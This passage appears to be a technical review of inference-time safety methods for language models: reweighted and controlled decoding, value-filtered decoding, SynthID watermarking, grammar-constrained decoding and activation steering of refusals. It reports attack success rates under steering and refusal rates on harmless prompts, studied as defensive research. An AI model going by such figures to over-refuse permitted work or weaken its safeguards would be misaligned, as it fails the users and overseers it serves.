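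Applied at every step, the rule has a simple overall effect. The denominator at each step is the probability of a safe ending before the choice, which is also the $V$ of the token chosen just before. When the steps are multiplied together, these terms cancel, leaving

$$p^*(\text{answer}) = \begin{cases} p(\text{answer})/P(S) & \text{if the answer is safe} \\ 0 & \text{if it is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

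An operator would get the same result by generating complete answers and discarding them until one was safe. If one safe answer was originally twice as likely as another, it remains twice as likely.

KL divergence measures how far a new distribution $q$ has moved from the original $p$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

For the ideal rule, the divergence is $-\ln P(S)$, the smallest value possible for any method that never gives an unsafe answer. The divergence is 0.11 if the model would have answered safely 90% of the time, and 4.6 if it would have done so 1% of the time.

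The rule can only redistribute probability among answers the model might already have given. If a model either complies with a dangerous request or refuses it, nearly all its safe answers are refusals, and the ideal rule will return a refusal. The rule can produce a useful partial answer only if the model already had a reasonable chance of writing one.

### Estimating where a token leads

Nobody can calculate $V$ exactly for a real model, because it depends on every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 200 tokens still to write, there are $10^{1000}$ continuations. Estimating $V$ by sampling also takes a lot of computation. Finishing the answer 50 times for each of 40 candidate tokens would take 2,000 trial answers to choose one token.

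Researchers therefore train a model to estimate $V$ from the unfinished text. Controlled decoding, a common approach, multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. This gives the best balance at each step between high expected $V$ and low KL divergence from the original model, but it is not equivalent to reweighting complete answers.

Suppose an operator wants to make each safe answer $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely relative to the unsafe ones. The correct weight for a token is then $1 - V + Ve^{\lambda}$, where $V$ is the probability that the token leads to a safe answer. With $\lambda = 5$, a token with an even chance of leading to a safe answer should get about half the weight of a token that is certain to. The usual formula for controlled decoding, $e^{\lambda V}$, gives it about a twelfth. Controlled decoding therefore penalizes uncertain tokens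 much more than a rule for complete answers would.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes token-level methods as heuristics because the exact next-token rule is intractable. The paper's own method scores answers by helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. Expected harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a small set of sample prompts is enough to find the $\lambda$ at which average harm meets a chosen limit. Among the methods that left the model's weights unchanged, generating several complete answers and keeping the highest-scoring one worked best. Judging finished answers avoids having to predict how a partial answer will turn out, but the user has to wait for all of them to be generated. The limit also applies only to average harm, so a few very harmful answers can pass if the rest are mild.

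Token-level methods damage the text when their weight is set high. Saglam and Kalogerias tested RAD, which adds $\beta$ times a reward model's score to the logits of likely tokens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and generated three short continuations of each. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger Llama model. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options.

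| RAD strength $\beta$ | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 61.7% | 3.54 |
| 10 | 40.4% | 3.65 |
| 50 | 14.1% | 4.47 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.07 |
| 300 | 2.2% | 17.03 |
| 500 | 1.0% | 30.02 |

As $\beta$ increases, further reductions in toxicity come with much larger increases in perplexity. Going from no intervention to $\beta = 50$ removed about three-quarters of the toxic cases and raised perplexity by a quarter. Going from 100 to 500 reduced toxic cases by another six percentage points and multiplied perplexity by five. Some increase is expected because a polite continuation of an offensive prompt is less predictable than an offensive one. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful.

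SASA, another method in the same tests, barely worked. Even at a strength of 500, it left 57.2% of prompts with a toxic continuation. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature of 0.1, which put nearly all the probability on one token, so SASA's adjustments could not shift enough of it.

### Limiting false interventions

Exponential weights alter the probabilities even when every likely token is reasonably safe. Value-filtered decoding, from Einbinder and colleagues, instead samples only from tokens whose estimated $V$ is at least a threshold $c$, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. The filter depends on a prediction of how the answer will end, unlike a mask that enforces a formal rule.

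The program draws a token in the usual way and keeps it if its estimated $V$ reaches the threshold. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, it keeps the one with the highest estimate. If every first draw passes, the answer is the same as the model would have written without this check.

A false intervention occurs when $V$ dips below $c$ during an answer that would have ended safely. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer to a given prompt is safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove that

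$$P(V \text{ ever falls below } c \mid \text{safe ending}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, the filter disturbs at most 4.8% of safe answers. Raising $c$ to 0.5 increases this limit to 11%. If $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, the limit is 43%. Averaging the limit over the prompts that lead to safe answers gives a limit for the whole service.

The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, as the model writes. Among answers that will end safely, the average of these odds stays at its starting value. Since the odds are also never negative, Ville's inequality applies, and the probability that they ever reach $k$ times their starting value is at most $1/k$. With $p = 0.9$, the odds start at 1/9. For $V$ to fall below 0.3, they must exceed 7/3, which is 21 times as high, so this happens in at most 1/21, or about 4.8%, of the answers that end safely.

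This bound assumes that the filter uses the true $V$. In the experiments, a small network estimated $V$ from the model's internal state, with an average calibration error between 13 and 20 percentage points on the three datasets. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold by a second method, conformal risk control. They ran the estimator on held-out answers labelled as safe and recorded the lowest estimate in each. They then chose the highest threshold that kept false interventions within a target rate $\alpha$, with a small correction for sample size.

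The second guarantee holds however poor the estimator is, but only if new safe answers are exchangeable with the held-out ones. In practice, this means they must come from the same mix of prompts, so a new kind of request can invalidate the guarantee. The limit is also an average over all safe answers. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the filter could alter every safe answer on a topic that makes up 5% of them. Meeting the limit does not ensure any gain in safety, since a useless estimator could meet it by hardly ever intervening.

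The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama 3.1 8B labelled answers as safe or unsafe, both to train the estimator and to evaluate the results. Its labels matched the researchers' labels on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280 answers. Without the filter, about 84% of answers to HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of answers to BeaverTails prompts were safe.

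| Target rate of false interventions | HH-RLHF: safe | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
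| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

At the 5% target, which an operator might find tolerable, the filter made no measurable difference to safety, although it changed about 17% of HH-RLHF answers. Without the filter, about 16% of all answers would have been unsafe. If the filter changed no more than 5% of the safe answers, then the unsafe answers it changed made up about 12 or 13% of all answers. It apparently changed most of the unsafe answers but often replaced them with other unsafe ones. A low threshold makes this likely, because a token passes if its estimated chance of a safe ending is even slightly above $c$.

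Larger gains came with many more false interventions. At the 45% target, unsafe answers to HH-RLHF prompts fell from about 16% to 6.5%, but the filter changed 56% of all answers. Even if it changed every unsafe answer, about seven in ten of its changes were to answers that were already safe.

Those changes seem to have been fairly mild. Between the 5% and 45% targets, the proportion of helpful answers fell only from 50% to 45%. Some of that fall is prevented harm, because the judge was told to count help with a crime as helpful if the user had asked for it. Using these proportions as proxies for residual harm and lost usefulness gives $g$ of about 0.4 and $h$ of about 0.1, comfortably better than random blocking. The proportions are only a crude guide, because they don't measure how harmful or useful each answer is.

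Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS. CARDS accepts or rejects tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their estimated value. All four methods used the same estimator. The other three altered every answer, while the filter's answers stayed much closer to the original text. The filter's balance of safety and helpfulness was similar or better on two datasets, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

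When the researchers added random errors to the estimates, the filter produced more safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. A threshold should be less sensitive to errors, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. However, these tests used controlled decoding only at the lowest of the five strengths used elsewhere in the study, so they provide little evidence about how it would compare at higher strengths.

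A false intervention can also make a safe answer unsafe. In one published example, a user asks how to make a crack pipe. The unfiltered answer discouraged drug use. At the 5% target, the filter rejected one token early on, and the new answer condemned drugs but then started to explain how to make the pipe. In another example, a safe answer about emotional manipulation became a list of tactics. Even with a perfect estimator, the filter could make a particular answer less safe, though it could not lower safety on average.

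### A live test of altered sampling

Most of these experiments used small models and automated judges. The largest live test of altered sampling was of a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested the watermark SynthID-Text on Google's Gemini chatbot.

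SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. A secret key and the last four tokens determine random scores for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the one with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners then compete in further rounds with new scores. Watermarked text therefore contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce, and someone with the key can detect the excess.

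The standard version leaves each word's probability unchanged on average. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the tournament has one round between two draws, with scores of 0 or 1. When A has the higher score, A wins unless both draws are B, so its probability is 0.84. When B has the higher score, A wins only if both draws are A, so its probability is 0.36. When the scores tie, A's probability stays at 0.6. Each token has the higher score a quarter of the time, and they tie half the time, so A's average probability is 0.6.

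Google sent a random fraction of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an ordinary one. Across about 20 million responses, the two models' thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and their thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a test with a smaller model, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. On the same smaller model, watermarking with a 30-round tournament made each token take 0.57% longer to generate.

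These results show that a company can alter how a model chooses words throughout a large public service without noticeably harming its answers. A safety intervention might do more harm, because it has to make some answers less likely, whereas the watermark leaves each word's average probability unchanged. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a stronger version that does distort the probabilities, which makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat lowers the quality of the text. Even the standard version makes repeated answers to the same question less varied.

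Overall ratings would also be poor at detecting damage from a rare intervention. Suppose a safety system altered 0.05% of answers, the proportion of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused in their trial, and ruined all of them. If users rated those answers about as often as any others, the overall approval rate would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. A better test would compare ratings of only the flagged answers, with and without the intervention, though it would still miss omissions that users did not notice.

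## Restricting what can be generated

Shifting probabilities only makes an unwanted answer less likely, but constrained decoding can rule it out if someone can formally specify what the output may look like. At each step, the program makes every token that would break the specification impossible. Developers mostly use the method so that other software can read a model's output, and most of the evidence comes from that use. The evidence is still relevant to safety because it shows what happens to an answer when a system blocks part of what the model would have written.

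### Masking and feasible mass

The rule is usually a grammar, which defines every valid string of a language, or a schema, which lists the fields a data record must contain. JSON, a common format for such records, puts field names and values between braces. As the model generates text, a parser computes the set $A$ of valid next tokens, which are those that still allow the text to end validly. At the start of a JSON record, $A$ contains little besides the opening brace.

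The program then masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. Finally it renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their total $F$ so that they add up to one again:

$$q(t) = \begin{cases} p(t)/F & \text{if } t \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad F = \sum_{t \in A} p(t)$$

$F$ is the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gave to valid tokens before the rule excluded any. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rule excludes the first, the feasible mass is 0.4 and the other two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

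Every valid token's probability grows by the same factor, $1/F$, so the KL divergence of the step is simply

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{t \in A} q(t) \ln \frac{q(t)}{p(t)} = \ln\frac{1}{F}$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that the divergence for a whole text is the expected sum of these costs along the masked path:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{1}{F_t}\right]$$

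A hundred steps with a feasible mass of 90% therefore cost 10.5 in total, more than two steps at 1%, which cost 9.2.

The feasible mass can be low even when the model's unrestricted output would be unobjectionable, because the model would have used a different layout. For example, Reddy and colleagues asked a model for $x$ in the equation $3(2x-1) = 81$ and allowed only a JSON record with a single field for the final answer. The feasible mass was near zero for the first few tokens and never rose above 0.53. The masked model answered 27, which is the intermediate value $2x-1$, instead of the correct answer, 14.

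### The example of 17 strings

Masking also changes how likely each valid answer is. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate this with a model that writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. If an operator let the model write freely and discarded invalid strings until a valid one appeared, each of the 17 valid strings would have a 1 in 17 chance of being the result.

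Masking allows both digits at the first step, so the model picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the only valid string is 00000, so the mask forces the other four zeros and the model produces 00000 half the time.

| Method | Probability of 00000 | Probability of each string starting with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Generating freely and rejecting invalid strings | 5.9% | 5.9% |
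| Masking | 50% | 3.1% |

The results differ because rejection starts over from the first digit, whereas masking keeps the digits already written. In free generation, the 15 invalid strings have a combined probability of 15/32. Rejection spreads this probability evenly over all the valid strings, whereas masking gives all of it to 00000, the only valid string with the same first digit. Both methods guarantee a valid string, but the KL divergence from free generation is 0.63 with rejection and 1.39 with masking.

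More generally, masking multiplies a valid text's original probability by $1/F$ at every step, so the texts that gain most are those where the model would usually have picked an invalid token along the way. To match rejection, the program would also have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end with a valid text. This is the ideal reweighting rule, applied to validity instead of safety. In the example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the probability of starting with 0 falls to 1/17.

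The same effect occurs in real code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library. The model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, a name that this version no longer has, 19% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which exists but computes something else. The mask allowed the model to begin with `matrix`, because some valid names start that way, and then excluded `rank`. This raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 58%, while that of the correct name hardly changed. The program would most likely have crashed on a missing function without the mask, but with it would most likely run and return a wrong result.

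### Accuracy and reasoning

Researchers disagree about how much masking reduces accuracy. Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Describing the required JSON format in the prompt lowered the share of correct answers by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. Enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 9 to 28 points. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, cites a different comparison, *The Format Tax*, in which the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and the mask by only 1.6. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that masking matched or outperformed free generation when the prompt and the expected format were the same.

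Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. In the MATH500 comparison, Reddy and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in any format, and the largest model fell from 70.8% to 47.6% when they added the mask. When they also required a valid format, the model scored 47.0% with a prompt alone and 47.6% with the mask. Masking therefore didn't reduce the number of correct answers available to a program that needs valid formatting, but it greatly reduced the number available to a person who can read any format. Most safety interventions act on text for people, so the drop from 70.8% to 47.6% is more relevant to them.

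It also matters whether the mask covers the reasoning. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the chance of sampling the correct answer if the rule permits that answer and the reasoning before it is already fixed. The proof is consistent with the example of the 17 strings, where masking made no valid string less likely than in free generation but did not make 16 of them any more likely. If the mask also covers the reasoning, it may remove good lines of thought as well as bad ones, and the proof no longer applies.

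Their experiments suggest letting a model reason freely and masking only the answer. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, got 45% right when it had to reason inside a JSON record and 66% when it reasoned in ordinary text first. Qwen3-8B, however, did better inside the record, with 78% against 72%. Masking the answer helped most when the rule contained information about the task, such as that the answer must have exactly four letters, and these rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Forcing the reasoning itself into a pattern was riskier. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6%.

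Even field names can affect accuracy, because the model reads them as part of its own text. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed a field's name from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, and kept everything else the same. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. An operator therefore can't assume that a format has no effect on the answers just because it restricts only their layout.

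### When constraints help

Small models often fail only because they get the format wrong, and they can benefit most from a mask. Reddy and colleagues measured this on GSM8K, counting an answer only if it was correct and in valid JSON. The last column shows results for one remedy for distortion, in which the model first writes a draft without the mask.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Format requested in the prompt | Masking | Free draft, then masking |
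|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5 | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| 7 | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| 14 | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

Masking more than tripled the score of the 1.5-billion model and lowered that of the largest, which rarely needed help with the format.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a similar pattern for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions in a text at once. One of them, Dream-7B, wrote 63.9% of function calls correctly when it always took the most likely token, but only 22.3% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Constraints restored most of the lost accuracy. The model's accuracy fell just as far when the calls had to be in Python instead of JSON, which suggests that it usually picked the right function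 but got the notation wrong.

A mask helps only if its rule accepts the answers that people want. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a mask that enforces the type rules of the programming language TypeScript. The mask rejected some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it. Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of a standard set of programming problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

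In one problem, the model began to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would normally have defined a few lines later. The mask rejected the name, and the model wrote the built-in `isNaN` instead. The program compiled but gave wrong results. The mask's checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 freely written programs that compiled. These rejections are the coding equivalent of false interventions, and they came from a rule that its designers could state exactly.

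Biagiola and colleagues then used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, because its grammar is small enough to cover completely. A complete mask improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the researchers removed features from the grammar, correctness fell by as much as 97% from its level with the complete mask.

Masking can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to answer GSM8K questions under constrained decoding. Much of this delay seems to come from the software, since *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to unconstrained generation after preparing each grammar.

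### Correcting the distortion

The simplest remedy is draft-conditioned decoding, the method in the last column of the table. The model first writes a draft without the mask, then writes its final answer under the mask with the draft in the prompt. Because the draft has settled the content, the formatting tokens become much more likely, so the feasible mass is high when the mask applies. Reddy and colleagues found that this method raised average accuracy from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5% across six models and four sets of problems. The user has to wait for the draft. The rule also covers only the final answer, so an operator who relies on it for safety must keep the draft from the user.

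AdapTrack corrects the distortion by backtracking. When the parser detects that most of the probability after a token leads to invalid text, the program recalculates how likely that token should have been. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with `matrix` should fall from 60% to 0.55% because `matrix_rank` is invalid. The program therefore keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses another token. Li, Li and colleagues prove that the valid texts explored this way keep their original relative probabilities.

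One test of AdapTrack used functions that had moved to a new place in TensorFlow, a software library. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B named the right function 11.0% of the time with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. The gain was smaller in real code from GitHub, where StarCoder2 7B improved from 29.8% to 41.4%, and smaller again on general programming problems, up to 7.8% over masking. AdapTrack needed about 20% more calls to the model in one setting and 60% more in another.

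Özgü and colleagues avoid going back by estimating where each token leads before choosing it. Their method, SHIM, trains a small formula on 1,000 free completions for each grammar. The formula uses the candidate token and the parser's state, which masking software already computes, to estimate the chance that the text will end up valid. Multiplying the masked probabilities by this estimate approximates the ideal correction. On 14 grammars for a logic notation, the version that best balanced accuracy and speed came closer than masking to the model's own distribution over valid texts in 12 cases, and its average KL divergence was between four and five times lower than masking's. It took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a method that corrects itself by repeated sampling. On four database queries, it did better than masking on three and worse on one. These tests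 measured how closely the output matched the model's distribution and did not check whether the answers were right.

The last remedy changes the model's weights. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) have a model write several masked answers to each input and train it to favour the better ones. A frozen copy of the original model scores the answers, so no person has to supply correct ones. It scores each answer by how likely it is given the input and by how well the input could be reconstructed from it. The second score penalises vague answers that are valid and probable but have lost information from the input. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the method beat ordinary masking by an average of 9.8 points. The largest gain was 22.8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, for a 1-billion-parameter model translating English into written sign-language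 notation. Answers take no longer to generate, but each new grammar requires new training. Beam search, a slower method that keeps several candidate texts as it generates, still did better on one task, finding names in text, where it scored 85.7% against 78.7% for GrammarRL with the largest model.

### What a grammar can guarantee

A grammar can rule out a harmful action if the action has a recognisable form. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) had a language model write new mechanics for a video game while the game was running, without a programmer checking the code. Their parser tracks which variables and functions exist at each point, so the model can write only programs that fit the game's scripting interface. They prove that, with some further limits on the language, every script will finish without an error. If such an interface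 has no command for deleting files, the model cannot write a script that deletes them, whatever the prompt.

No method based on a guard's estimate can give a guarantee this strong. Amer and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule it out, because an algorithm can decide whether a program fits a grammar. In the loss model, residual harm is zero if every permitted output is harmless, and lost usefulness depends on how many legitimate requests the permitted outputs can serve. A service that only looks up train times may lose almost no usefulness, while a general assistant would lose most of it.

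However, the guarantee covers only the form of the output. A grammar can restrict an agent to sending messages and still leave the text of each message open. Similarly, if a service may reply only "safe" or "unsafe" when someone asks about combining two medicines, the mask limits the model to those two answers, but the model can still choose the wrong one, which could kill someone.

No grammar can define harm in free text, because the same words can be harmless in another context and a writer can always express the same harm in different words. An operator can turn a list of banned phrases into a mask that stops the model from ever producing those exact phrases, much as some services filter out memorised text. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues suggest using constraints to filter prohibited words or patterns, but they ran only a preliminary test, on film reviews.

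A paraphrase would get past such a mask, and better decoding would probably make paraphrases more common. AdapTrack succeeds because it finds another way to express what the model was going to write, such as `linalg.matrix_rank` when `matrix_rank` is unavailable. If the model was going to write something harmful, the same method would help it find a permitted wording. Plain masking would more often derail the answer, which might reduce the harm, but only by accident. Masking would also derail harmless answers that happened to contain a banned phrase.

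### Constraints and declining to act

Format constraints can also prevent a model from refusing. Lee tested a related risk in ordinary use, when a model has to choose a suitable software tool, or none if none fits. Each of the 200 requests had two versions, one offering ten tools that included a suitable one and the other offering ten unsuitable tools. A mask limited the reply to the ten tool names and the word "None", so the model could always decline. Lee tested three small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on requests in English and Korean.

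The mask made the models better at picking a tool in all six combinations of model and language. It made them clearly worse at declining in four, and clearly better in none. The worst case was the smallest model in English, which correctly declined 65.0% of the time without the mask and 35.5% with it. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 8.8 points in English and nothing measurable in Korean, so the mask may do less harm to larger models, but the study did not test any larger than this one.

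Part of the effect came from cutting the answer short. The masked reply had to fit on one line, while the free reply had room for an explanation. Lee added a third condition in which the model wrote freely but stopped at the end of the first line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered correct declining by 20.0 points and adding the list of names raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the free and masked replies would have shown almost no change. In English, most of the loss came from the list.

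Feasible mass, the probability a model gives to the permitted list, helps to explain which requests were at risk. In an exploratory analysis, the damage was unrelated to the probability outside the list when that probability was below about 48%, but rose steeply above that level. A model may give high probability to a refusal that starts with a phrase not on the list. Renormalising then moves that probability to the options on the list, including tool names.

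The mask did correct 698 replies to requests that a model should have declined, all of which had been marked wrong when the model was stopped at the first line. In 545 of these cases, the earlier reply had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the mask repairs output without improving judgment. Averaged over both kinds of request, it raised accuracy by 7.7 points, so an operator who looked only at the overall score would miss that the system had become more likely to act when it should not.

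## Steering the model's internal activations

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to a model's activations as the model generates each token. It requires only examples of the behaviour, whereas token masking requires the operator to write a formal rule. The model returns to normal once the operator stops adding the vector.

### Making a steering vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. To make a steering vector for refusal, researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, one that it refuses and one that it answers. They record the activations at a chosen layer, usually for the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

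$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h \in R} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h \in C} h$$

$R$ and $C$ are the activations for the refused and answered prompts. When a new request arrives, the program adds the vector to the activation $h$ at that layer, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic form of the method, which adds a multiple of a vector to the model's activations. The vector is the average activation for refused prompts minus the average for answered ones. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 0) for answered ones. The vector would be (2, 1). Steering at a strength of 0.5 would add half of it, moving a new prompt's activation from (1.2, 0.1) to (2.2, 0.6), roughly halfway between the two averages.

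Averaging cancels random differences between the two sets and keeps the consistent ones. If the refused prompts also mention violence more often, the vector will partly represent violence. Researchers can reduce this problem with matched examples. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) combined each of 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers, so both sets covered the same topics.

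### Strength as a dial

Changing the steering strength $\lambda$ has a graded effect if later layers detect a behaviour through a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h$. Adding the steering vector $r$ changes this sum by $\lambda\,(w \cdot r)$, so doubling the strength doubles the change. The idea that models represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Adding the vector after the last layer would shift each token's logit by a nearly constant amount, much like a fixed logit bias. If the vector is added at a middle layer, the remaining layers combine it with information about the request, so its effect on each token can depend on context.

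Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how steering strength affects behaviour in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 4. Average ratings changed almost linearly with strength as long as the text stayed coherent. Adding random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the effects came from the chosen directions.

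A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between prompts. Braun (2026), in a thesis on steering vectors, found that their effects vary from one prompt to another and are unreliable for many behaviours. A refusal vector at half strength does not necessarily produce a partial answer, because a smooth rise in the refusal rate may come from individual prompts switching from compliance to refusal at different strengths. Most safety research on steering aims for refusals, so the user is still blocked even though the steering strength is graded.

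Steering a model too strongly damages its text. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online post, calls the usable range of steering strengths the "viable steering window". Its tests steered Gemma 3 models towards calling a falcon an owl, while checking whether they could still solve simple coding problems. Smaller models were easier to steer, so results from small models may not apply to the largest ones.

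### Training a model to tolerate steering

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) measured how much steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards harmless replies lowered the quality of its responses. They then tried to reduce this loss with KL-then-steer, which trains the model beforehand so that steering affects quality less. GPT-4 rated quality out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations.

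| Strength | Original model: successful attacks | Original model: quality | Trained model: successful attacks | Trained model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 6.53 | 20.4% | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 6.05 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 17.6% | 4.67 | 17.6% | 5.17 |

For the original model, raising the steering strength from 0 to 0.5 lowered quality by about half a point, and raising it further to 0.75 lowered quality by another 1.4 points. Stickland and colleagues note that a one-point loss can be roughly equivalent to halving the computing power used to pre-train a model.

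KL-then-steer trains the model on ordinary requests while adding random steering vectors at random strengths. It minimises the average KL divergence between the steered model's token probabilities and those of the original, unsteered model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D\big(p_{v}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Steering still worked on attack prompts after this training, although the training could in principle have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. It still worked because the attack prompts were unlike the ordinary requests used in training. At a steering strength of 0.5, the trained model resisted attacks better than the original and lost little quality, but at 0.75 its quality still fell sharply.

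However, ordinary safety fine-tuning without any steering did better, reducing successful attacks to 14.3% with a quality score of 6.43. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful alongside fine-tuning but does not replace it. The advantage of steering is that an operator can change the vector without retraining. The same trained model also tolerated a vector that made it 45% less likely to choose an answer just because the user had suggested it.

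### Steering only some requests

An operator can avoid much of the damage by steering only suspicious requests, as CARE did by intervening only in flagged text. When Stickland and colleagues used a guard to select which prompts to steer, the model kept much more of its original quality than it did with steering on every prompt, and was only slightly less resistant to attacks.

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, builds the guard into the steering method. Lee and colleagues use two vectors: a behaviour vector $v$, which induces refusal, and a condition vector $c$, which represents a class of prompts. The program compares the prompt's activation with the condition vector and steers only if their similarity $s$ passes a threshold $\theta$:

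$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s(h,c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity depends on the angle between the activation and the condition vector, not their lengths. At some layers, harmful prompts have lower similarity than harmless ones, so the comparison is reversed. A search over training prompts finds the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

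Lee and colleagues made a condition vector from 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts. In their main results, three steered models refused 83% to 91% of new harmful prompts and 2% to 6% of harmless ones. Operators can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions. They can also reverse a condition so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

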